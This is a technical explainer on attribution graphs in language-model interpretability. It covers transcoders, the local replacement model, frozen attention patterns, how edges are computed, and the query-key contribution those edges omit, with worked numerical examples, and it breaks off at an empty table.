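# Attribution through frozen attention patterns and the missing query-key contribution

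## Attention heads, features and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are components of the model's internal activity that a person can often name, such as "this text concerns basketball" or "say a word starting with D", and its weighted edges show how much each component contributed to the next. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the technique its current form. To keep the arithmetic simple, the method takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point in the text. The model's query-key circuit determines this, so a standard attribution graph leaves out the query-key contribution.

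### The residual stream and the attention head

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it back to them. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it next.

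Each block adds its output to the residual stream and can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact. An analyst can split the sum into its terms and trace each one to the later blocks that read it.

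MLPs work on one position at a time. Moving information between positions is the job of attention, and each attention block contains several *heads* that do this in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. Take one head and two positions: the *query position* $q$, which is the token that is attending, and a *key position* $k$, which is a token it may attend to (in these models, itself or an earlier one). The head has four learned matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at $q$ into a query vector, the key matrix $W_K$ turns the stream at $k$ into a key vector, and the dot product of the two is the *attention score*:

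$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k) = x_q^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_k$$

In practice most models also divide this by a constant. A function called the softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights $A_{qk}$ that sum to 1 over the key positions. These weights are the *attention pattern*. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a vector from each key position, the head averages those vectors using the weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back into the stream at the query position:

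$$\text{output}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

In this form, the four matrices appear only as two products, which Elhage and colleagues treated as the real objects of study. The *QK circuit*, $W_Q^T W_K$, uses the streams at both positions to determine where the head attends. The *OV circuit*, $W_O W_V$, uses only the stream at the key position to determine what the head moves from there.

Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, the query word affects how much information a head moves from an earlier word but not what information it moves. This leads to errors in very small models. Suppose a single head helps a one-layer model complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and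 "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

The separation also makes it possible to run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the recorded patterns in place of the softmax outputs. In the second run $A_{qk}$ is constant, so each head is a linear map that multiplies its inputs by fixed matrices and adds the results. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, every logit is then a linear function of the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues called this freezing the attention patterns. It lets researchers study what a transformer does given its patterns separately from how it computes them.

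### Features and transcoders

Real models also have MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and freezing attention doesn't simplify them. An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are its neurons. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs largely unsolved because they had found few neurons they could interpret individually. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

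Sparse dictionaries are meant to separate concepts that are spread across many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, with an encoder vector that determines how strongly it activates on a given input and a decoder vector that gives the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes feature activity. Each feature is active on few tokens, and a person can often describe its meaning after reading the texts that activate it most.

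An SAE describes what a vector contains, which is not enough to trace a computation. Even with one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, an input feature may affect an output feature through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A gradient gives the size of this effect on one prompt, but the gradient changes with the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames as an example. An experiment on one sentence might show that an input feature for Polish surnames activates a particular output feature, but it would not show whether English surnames do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

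Dunefsky and colleagues turned to the *transcoder*, an idea that others had proposed but not developed. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. The only nonlinearity left is the one that sets how active each feature is. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. The first feature's contribution to the second's input is therefore its activation times the dot product of the two vectors, with no neurons in between. Transcoder features also seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

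Ameisen and colleagues used a larger variant, the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace several near-duplicates in successive layers. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features. CLTs require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one for an open model of 9 billion parameters takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-center graphics chip. Per-layer transcoders also work, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used them to study the open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

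Circuit tracing may not need a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as nodes and made the MLPs linear by fixing part of the activation function. Llama's MLPs use the function $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. On a given prompt, they held $\sigma(x)$ at its computed value, so the function only multiplies $x$ by a constant. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, with every other neuron held at its average value. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers these copies supply around half of all feature activity, and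 in the Gemma models well over half. Transcoders still did better on narrow concepts. The best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase for 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

The MLP needs a linear replacement, and a transcoder is one of several options. The choice doesn't affect how attention is treated. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention pattern, just as the transcoder methods do.

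### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP in a model with transcoder features produces a rough copy that can run by itself. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model. On prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, their best version chose the same next token as the original half the time. Small reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer.

To explain a single prompt they build something more exact, the *local replacement model*. Transcoder features take the place of the MLPs. At each layer and token position, the builder adds an error term equal to the difference between what the MLP really produced on this prompt and what the transcoder predicted. The attention patterns become constants, fixed at the values the original model computed. So do the normalization denominators. (Before a block reads the stream, a transformer divides the vector by a measure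 of its size. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the input is nonlinear, and dividing by a constant is not.)

The local replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and logits on the one prompt it was built for. The error terms force this match, so it isn't evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. To test whether the mechanism is right, they have to change a feature's activation in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

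### The attribution graph

With those substitutions made, the input to each feature is a sum of linear contributions from earlier components, and the attribution graph is a record of the sums. It contains four types of node, each tied to a token position:

- token embeddings, where the graph begins;
- features that are active on the prompt;
- *error nodes*, one for each error term, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them;
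- output logits for the likeliest next tokens, where the graph ends.

The weight of an edge from one node to another is the amount the first added to the second directly, without passing through any other feature. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. An edge may run along the residual stream at a single position, through the OV circuits of one or more heads, or both, in which case its weight is the total. Raw graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behavior explained. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the graph in the same way but traces the score of a linear probe, a direction in the stream that serves as a detector for some concept, instead of a logit.

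Qwen-3 14B, the largest model whose graphs Hanna and Ameisen traced, continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They feed features that promote the article, which feed the logit for "an". The edges are hypotheses about causes, and an intervention supported them here. Setting the planned-word features to zero made the model worse at producing "an" where "an" was correct, but barely affected cases where "a" was correct. Error nodes can prevent this kind of tracing. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace the origin of the refusal because nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes.

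Attribution graphs also have no edges for effects on where heads attend, a gap unrelated to reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features at the end of the prompt that promote the right initial. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. The authors suspect that it matters mainly by steering where heads attend.

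The graph also doesn't explain the attention behind the three paths that do appear. A transcoder reads and writes at one position, so any influence between features at different positions has to travel through attention, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) observes. The edge from "Digital" to the features that promote "D" exists because some head at the end of the prompt attended to "Digital". The edge's weight includes the attention pattern as a fixed multiplier, but the graph doesn't show why the head attended to that word and not to "National" or "The".

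## How an edge is computed when attention is held fixed

An edge is a single number, such as the contribution of "Digital" to a feature that promotes "D". Software computes it by backpropagation, which starts from one value late in a computation and works backward to find how much that value would change per unit of change in each earlier one. These rates make up the gradient. In an ordinary network, the gradient is reliable only for very small changes. When every attention pattern and normalization denominator is held constant, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so the gradient is the same for changes of any size. Multiplying the gradient by a source's output therefore gives that source's whole contribution.

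### Forward once, then backward

The model first runs normally on the prompt. The software records each head's attention pattern, each normalization denominator, the activation of every active feature, and the error at every MLP.

The software then treats certain values as constants during the backward pass. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, and the machine-learning library PyTorch implements it as `.detach()`. Ameisen and colleagues apply it to the normalization denominators, the MLP outputs and the attention patterns. Normalization becomes a fixed rescaling because its denominators are constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant also prevents the gradient from passing through the features between a source and a target. Those features have their own edges, so each edge measures only the influence that reaches the target without passing through them.

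A change to the residual stream at an earlier token normally alters a head's output by changing both the vector that the head moves and the attention pattern. The full gradient has a term for each. Stopping the gradient at the attention patterns treats them as constants, leaving only the term for the moved vector, the fixed matrix $A_{qk}W_OW_V$.

The software picks a target feature. The target's *preactivation*, meaning its input before the activation threshold, is the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's encoder vector, plus a bias. The gradient of that dot product with respect to the stream is the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen therefore inject the encoder vector where the target reads the stream and backpropagate it to every earlier layer and token position. The result at each layer and position is a vector with the same dimension as the stream, giving the direction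 to which the target is sensitive there, counting every route through attention heads and residual connections.

To get an edge, the software takes the dot product of the arriving vector with whatever the source wrote at that place:

- for a feature, its decoder vector times its activation;
- for a token, its embedding;
- for an error node, the error vector.

A single backward pass produces a vector at every place in the model, so it yields all the edges into one target. The software repeats the pass for each target. When the target is an output logit, Hanna and Ameisen inject that token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. The subtraction removes any influence that would raise every token's logit by the same amount, since such an influence wouldn't change the model's probabilities.

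### The edge formula

Ameisen and colleagues write the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^T J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers where the two features read the stream. The source writes at layer $\ell$ using the decoder vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$. A cross-layer feature has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the edge sums the effects of all its writes before the target. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has one term.

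$J_\ell$ is a *Jacobian*, a matrix of rates of change between two vectors. It relates the stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to the stream where the target reads it, with the stop-gradients in place. The backward pass computes $J_\ell\,e_t$ without building the matrix, which would have millions of entries for every pair of positions in a large model.

The factor $w_{s\to t}$ is a *virtual weight*, the connection strength that the two features would have if the local replacement model were one large network with a direct connection between every pair of features. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for the implicit connection between two distant layers that communicate through the residual stream. Their virtual weight is a product of learned weights, so it is the same for every input. The virtual weight in an attribution graph is specific to one prompt, because $J_\ell$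 contains that prompt's attention patterns and normalization denominators. The same two features can therefore have a strong connection in one prompt and none in another, even though the model's parameters are the same.

### From one edge to many paths

The Jacobian hides a sum over routes. Elhage and colleagues showed how to expose it in attention-only models. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the linear maps that two successive attention layers apply once their patterns are constants. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector $x$ that enters the pair comes out as

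$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1)\,x = x + H_1x + H_2x + H_2H_1x$$

The four terms correspond to the vector staying in the residual stream throughout, passing through only the first layer's heads, passing through only the second layer's heads, and passing through both in turn. Each $H$ is a sum over heads, so the terms can be expanded further until each is a single chain of heads and residual steps.

Ameisen and colleagues apply the same expansion to $J_\ell$. A path takes one step per layer. A residual step leaves the vector as it is and stays at the same token. A step through head $h$ moves the vector from a key position $k$ to a query position $q$, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and scales it by the stored pattern weight $A^h_{qk}$. Multiplying the steps gives the map for the whole path, and adding the paths gives the Jacobian:

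$$J_\ell = \sum_{p}\ \prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = I \ \text{ or } \ A^{h}_{qk}\,(W_O^{h} W_V^{h})^T$$

The transpose appears because $J_\ell$ maps the encoder vector from the target back to the source. The formula treats the fixed rescaling from normalization as part of the OV matrix. The pattern weights enter as fixed numbers, and the query and key matrices don't appear.

In an invented example, a source feature has activation 4 at an earlier token, a target feature reads the residual stream at a later token, and only three paths between them matter. To get a path's OV gain, we apply the path's OV matrices to the source's decoder vector, then take the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector.

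| Path | Pattern weight | OV gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 4 × 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.4 |
| Two successive heads | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.3 |
| **Edge** | | | **1.5** |

The table has no row for a path made only of residual steps, because such a path never leaves its token. Along the two-head path, the first head copies the source's information to a token between the source and the target, and the second head reads it from there. Head 2 attends to the source fairly strongly, but its OV circuit maps the source's vector to one that contributes negatively to the target.

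The graph shows only the edge weight of 1.5. A single head with a pattern weight of 0.75 and a gain of 0.5 would produce the same edge. If the source's activation fell from 4 to 2, the local replacement model would halve the edge to 0.75. The real model might behave differently, because a weaker source could also change where the heads attend.

Real edges have far more than three paths. In a stretch of ten layers with 16 heads each, there are 17 possible steps at every layer, which gives about two trillion sequences of steps before counting the different tokens that each sequence could visit. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. Backpropagation can still compute the edge because it merges the paths at every layer instead of listing them, but this merging also means that it does not show how much of the edge each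 head carried.

### Why the contributions add up to the preactivation

The stream at the point where the target reads it is a sum. In the local replacement model, each term began either as something a node wrote or as a constant bias, and then went through fixed linear maps. Let $u_s$ be the vector that node $s$ wrote, $M_s$ the total of all the paths from that node to the target, and $c$ the part that comes from biases. The target's preactivation $h_t$, with encoder bias $b_t$, is then

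$$h_t = e_t\cdot\Big(\sum_s M_s u_s + c\Big) + b_t = \sum_s e_t\cdot M_s u_s \;+\; (e_t\cdot c + b_t)$$

Each term in the last sum is an edge, except that a cross-layer feature writes more than once, so its edge is the sum of all its terms. The sum includes the edges from error nodes. Without them, it would differ from the true preactivation by whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

Suppose the target feature in the invented example also receives 2.1 from other features, 0.5 from token embeddings and −0.4 from error nodes, and that its biases total −0.7. Adding the edge of 1.5 gives a preactivation of 3.0. If that exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active and passes its value on to later targets. Because the threshold is nonlinear, the additive breakdown ends at the preactivation and resumes with the feature's outgoing edges.

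With a poor transcoder, more of the total comes from error nodes, but the sum still balances.

### From a search for paths to a software library

Dunefsky and colleagues worked out attribution through attention heads in 2024. They noticed that an earlier component can affect a head's output through both the QK and the OV circuit, and that the combined effect can be very nonlinear. Like Elhage and colleagues, they treated the attention pattern as fixed. They acknowledged that this kept them from seeing QK composition, in which an earlier component's output helps determine where a later head attends. They thought the approach was still worthwhile because what a head takes from each token is informative by itself.

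With the pattern fixed, a head passes the target's encoder vector back to a source token in a simple form:

$$p = A_{qk}\,(W_OW_V)^T e_t$$

Dunefsky and colleagues treated $p$ as another feature vector. Its dot product with the output of any earlier component gives that component's contribution through this head. Its dot products with the token embeddings show which words would activate the target most strongly if the head moved them. The analyst can repeat the step from $p$, going back through another head or transcoder feature, until the path reaches the input. The result equals "input times gradient", an older measure for explaining neural networks. For normalization, they used a scaling constant estimated by comparing the vector's length before and after the operation.

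Their program searched greedily. In each round, it extended every path by one step in all possible ways and kept only the few with the largest attributions. It then merged the surviving paths into a graph, counting each shared stretch only once. A head reading from a particular token was a separate step in these paths, so the user could see which head had moved the information, whereas the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include the heads within the edges.

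*Dunefsky and colleagues'* contemporaries took a similar route.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also replaces the MLPs with transcoders, and uses one backward pass to isolate the relevant subgraph for an input. It then separately analyzes where the important heads attend.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the per-head formula outside attribution graphs, to label features automatically. For each text that activates a feature, they compute the contribution of every pair of a head and an earlier token, and keep the pairs with contributions far larger than the rest. They then mask the other words and ask a language model to describe what is left. This helps with features whose trigger lies elsewhere in the text, such as one that activates on references to things already mentioned. Their calculation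 also takes the pattern weight as given.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that implements the method of Ameisen and colleagues. The user supplies a model, its transcoders and a prompt. The library selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and traces back from them. It returns an adjacency matrix, which gives the direct effect of each node on each other node. The target can also be a difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why a model ranked "is" above "are". Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so the library loads their decoders from disk only when needed. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools for feature circuits handled at most 2 billion.

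According to Hanna and colleagues, some researchers previously set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model, which takes a forward pass per feature. Others used gradients of the full nonlinear model, which are faster to compute but give rougher estimates. Freezing makes the gradient exact and the edges additive, and it takes one backward pass per target. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 2,000. About 2,000 backward passes therefore cover up to two million pairs of features.

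Most users don't need the incoming edges of every feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the logits and compute incoming edges first for the features with the most influence found so far. Hanna and Ameisen stop after the 7,500 most influential features. Their graphs take a few seconds to compute for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Hanna and colleagues warn users of the library that its circuits often miss features that matter for attention.

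### The same restriction in image models

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends circuit-tracer to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that answers questions about images, and keeps the attention patterns frozen. The model turns an image into 256 tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the text. Image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the graph needs edges from later image tokens to earlier ones, which a text-only graph never has. The edge formula is otherwise the per-layer version of the one above. A graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100.

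Yang and colleagues tested some of the resulting circuits by intervention. They gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the features for Mars's appearance, and switched on features from the graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth. The experiment supports the part of the graph that runs from visual features to the answer, but it doesn't test why the text tokens attended to particular patches of the picture.

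In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise in several steps. In the layers they study, text and image have separate residual streams that exchange information only through joint attention. Each graph covers one target feature at one position and one denoising step. They hold the attention probabilities at their computed values, gather all the biases into one constant, and run a backward pass from the target. The remaining contributions add up exactly to the target's preactivation minus that constant. Because the frozen attention spans both streams, the gradient passes from image to text and produces edges between them.

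A complete graph is impractical because there are so many image positions. Mazur and colleagues allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100, and use them on the features that seem to matter most for the target. Their breakdown of the total shows that an exact sum can still be far from a full explanation. For targets in the image stream, features in the pruned graph account for 46% of the preactivation after subtracting biases, error nodes for 30%, and input embeddings for 12%, with thresholds and pruning accounting for the rest. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84%.

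The edges still led to a prediction that held up when tested. In graphs for 20 image features, edges that start in the text stream carry 89.9% of the attribution at the first of four denoising steps and 5.4% at the last. This suggests that the prompt matters mainly at the start, so suppressing text features should affect the image more in early steps than in late ones. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

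In these graphs, a text feature can reach an image feature only through joint attention, so every such edge has a stored attention probability as a multiplier. Mazur and colleagues list the same limitation that applies to language models. Their graphs show the routes information takes through attention, but not why the model attends along those routes.

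## What the fixed pattern leaves out

An attribution graph treats each attention weight as a constant, but in the real model the weights depend on the features at the query and key positions. By changing these weights, a feature can change a head's output without supplying any of the information the head moves. For small changes, calculus gives the size of this missing effect.

### The two parts of the derivative

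Consider one head at one query position, and one target feature that reads the head's output. Let $u_k$ be the amount the head would add to the target's preactivation if it attended to key position $k$ alone. This is the head's OV contribution, $e_t\cdot W_OW_V\,x_k$, where $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The query position stays the same throughout, so $A_k$ and $s_k$ can stand for the attention weight and score at key $k$. The head's actual contribution is the average of the $u_k$, weighted by the pattern:

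$$y = \sum_k A_k\,u_k$$

A small change in some feature's activation can alter both factors in each product. By the product rule,

$$dy = \underbrace{\sum_k A_k\,du_k}_{\text{value part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k u_k\,dA_k}_{\text{pattern part}}$$

The attribution graph keeps the value part, which covers changes in the information at the key positions. The stop-gradient removes the pattern part by setting every $dA_k$ to zero.

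The pattern part is easier to interpret in terms of scores. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$dA_k = A_k\Big(ds_k - \sum_j A_j\,ds_j\Big)$$

so a key gains weight only if its score rises by more than the average rise, weighted by the pattern. Substituting this into the pattern part and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_k u_k\,dA_k = \sum_k A_k\,ds_k\,(u_k - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j A_j\,u_j$$

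For a single head, $\bar u$ is the same as $y$. Each term multiplies the attention a key already receives, the change in its score, and the difference between its contribution and the average contribution. If every score rises by the same amount, the terms sum to zero. The sum is also zero if every key would contribute the same amount to the target, because where the head attends then makes no difference.

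The score depends on the stream at both the query and the key position, so a small change in it has two terms:

$$ds_k = (W_Q\,dx_q)\cdot(W_K\,x_k) + (W_Q\,x_q)\cdot(W_K\,dx_k)$$

This gives a feature three routes to the target through the pattern.

A feature at the attending token changes the query vector, which changes every key's score. The output rises if attention shifts toward keys with above-average contributions.

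On the key side, a feature at key position $k$ changes only that key's score, so its total effect through the pattern is $A_k\,ds_k\,(u_k-y)$.

The third route is competition between keys. The weights sum to 1, so raising one key's score takes weight away from every other key. For $j \ne k$, $dA_j = -A_j A_k\,ds_k$. A feature at a token that contributes nothing to the target ($u_k = 0$) can therefore still lower the output by drawing attention away from tokens that raise it.

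A feature at a key position can affect a head's output through both the values and the attention pattern, while a feature at the query position affects it only through the pattern, unless the head also attends to that position. Freezing the pattern omits the pattern effect at every head on every path, so the attribution may miss many terms when an early feature's target is many layers later.

### A head with two keys

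Suppose a head can attend to two earlier tokens. The first has information that the target responds to, with $u_1 = 1$, and the second has nothing relevant, with $u_2 = 0$. A single feature at the query position gives the first token a score of 2, and the second token's score is 0.

The exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the head contributes 0.881 to the target. Without the query feature, both scores would be 0, so the head would divide its attention evenly and contribute 0.5. The query feature therefore adds 0.381 to the head's contribution, but its frozen edge through this head is zero because the head moves nothing from the query position.

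A feature can also increase the output by lowering a competing token's score. Suppose the first token's score of 2 comes from something else, and a feature at the second token lowers that token's score from 2 to 0. Removing this feature would make the two scores equal and reduce the output from 0.881 to 0.5. If the feature adds nothing to $u_2$, its frozen edge is also zero.

### Why restoring the gradient is not enough

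An obvious remedy is to remove the stop-gradient on the pattern and count the pattern part too. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to the first score is $A_1(u_1-y)$, or $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.105$. Multiplying by the score of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.21, but the true effect is 0.38. The gap widens as the score rises:

| First token's score | Head's output | Effect of the query feature, estimated from the gradient | True effect |
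|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.015 | 0.498 |

At a score of 6, the query feature is responsible for half the output, and the gradient misses nearly all of that contribution. With two keys, the first key's weight is an S-shaped function of the difference between the scores. When one key has nearly all the attention, the softmax is *saturated*. The curve is almost flat there, so a slightly lower score changes the weight very little. Removing the feature altogether moves the score back to the steep part of the curve. The problem is general. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall without a stored cache of keys and values, derives the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query vector and proves that saturation suppresses it.

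Saturation had already caused trouble in work that predates attribution graphs. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a reference prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Testing every component requires a separate forward pass for each, and a model with 70 billion parameters can have 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

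*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the true effects in Pythia-12B, an open model. In one test, the model had to name Barcelona's country, and the reference prompt replaced Barcelona and Spain with Beijing and China. Attribution patching gave low rankings to many components that mattered. Many of these were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention pattern considerably, as saturation would predict.

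Their remedy, the *QK fix*, doesn't use a gradient for the softmax at all. It recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{new}} - A_k\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of the model's behavior. In the two-key example, we can use the target's preactivation as $\mathcal{L}$. Its derivatives with respect to the two weights are $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$. Removing the query feature lowers the first weight by 0.381, so the formula gives the exact change. The formula is also exact at a score of 6.

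The fix takes less computation than two forward passes to cover all the queries and keys in a model. On the Barcelona prompt, it accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components, and a second correction for effects that cancel contributed less. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank components, but not how close they are to the true effect sizes. The fix still assumes that everything after the softmax responds linearly, and it rates whole query and key vectors instead of the features that compose them.

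Gradients can also vanish when several keys hold the same information. For example, if three keys have scores of 6, 6 and 0 and contributions of 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0.999. Setting either high score to zero only lowers the output to 0.998, because the softmax shifts the weight to the other key. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0.667. If one query feature supplied both scores, removing it would reduce the target's input from this head by a third, while the gradient would predict a drop of 0.007.

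Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this *attention self-repair*. They write the derivative for one score as a sum of comparisons between keys, which is the formula above in another form:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k\,(u_j-u_k)$$

A term is small if either key has little weight or if the two contributions are similar. When all the strongly attended keys contribute the same amount, every term is small, even if the target depends heavily on those keys as a group. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in several open models and found them on every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

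Edin and colleagues recompute the softmax during the backward pass at a higher *temperature*, which means they divide the scores by a constant, in this case 2. This flattens the attention pattern, so that keys with different contributions receive enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing. In their tests, the adjusted gradient came closer than the ordinary one to the effect of removing the two largest scores together. They chose the adjustment by experiment, and they acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right quantity. If an upstream change would alter only one of the scores, the small effect of that score alone is the correct answer.

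Edin and colleagues also correct for double counting, which arises because the attention score is a product of a query and a key. Suppose an input of 3 feeds both a query, through a weight of 4, and a key, through a weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180, so removing the input lowers the score by 180. The gradient-based estimate is 360, because it counts the whole product once for the query and again for the key. Edin and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at such multiplications. They call this an oversimplification, since a component may contribute much more to either the query or the key than to the other.

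These changes, combined with fixed normalization denominators, produced an average score of 2.13 on a benchmark for finding the components behind a behavior. The best earlier method tested on every task scored 1.56, and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.93. Edin and colleagues also removed each change in turn on a related task, rating input tokens. Removing the halving often reduced scores sharply, while removing the temperature adjustment usually made little difference, so the temperature adjustment probably isn't the main reason for the improvement.

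### How the edges can add up and still omit a cause

The edges into a target sum to its preactivation, apart from biases. This holds even in the two-key example, where the graph attributes the full 0.881 to whatever wrote the useful information at the first token and nothing to the query feature.

A sum of this kind divides up the activity that occurred on the prompt, but it doesn't give the effect of removing each cause. Removing the information at the first token would lower the output by 0.881, and removing the query feature would lower it by 0.381. These effects total 1.262, which is more than the output, because 0.381 of the output requires both the information and the extra attention. Contributions that must add up to 0.881 can't equal both removal effects, so any such method needs a rule for dividing the shared 0.381. Freezing the pattern assigns all of it to the source of the information.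 The query feature's edge is zero because of that rule, so the zero doesn't measure the feature's importance.

Error nodes cover only what the transcoders fail to reconstruct, so they don't reveal the omission. With perfect transcoders, every error node would vanish, but the query feature's edge would still be zero.

Pruning can make the problem worse, because it calculates each node's influence on the output from the frozen edges. A feature that matters only because it directs attention has no influence by this measure, so pruning removes it. Ameisen and colleagues considered the resulting graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, including multiple-choice questions.

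### Interventions with attention fixed or free

When researchers test a graph by intervening on the real model, the result depends on whether they let the model recompute its attention patterns after the intervention. The table shows how much each of four interventions on the two-key head changes the output from its starting value of 0.881.

| Intervention | Pattern fixed | Pattern recomputed |
|---|---|---|
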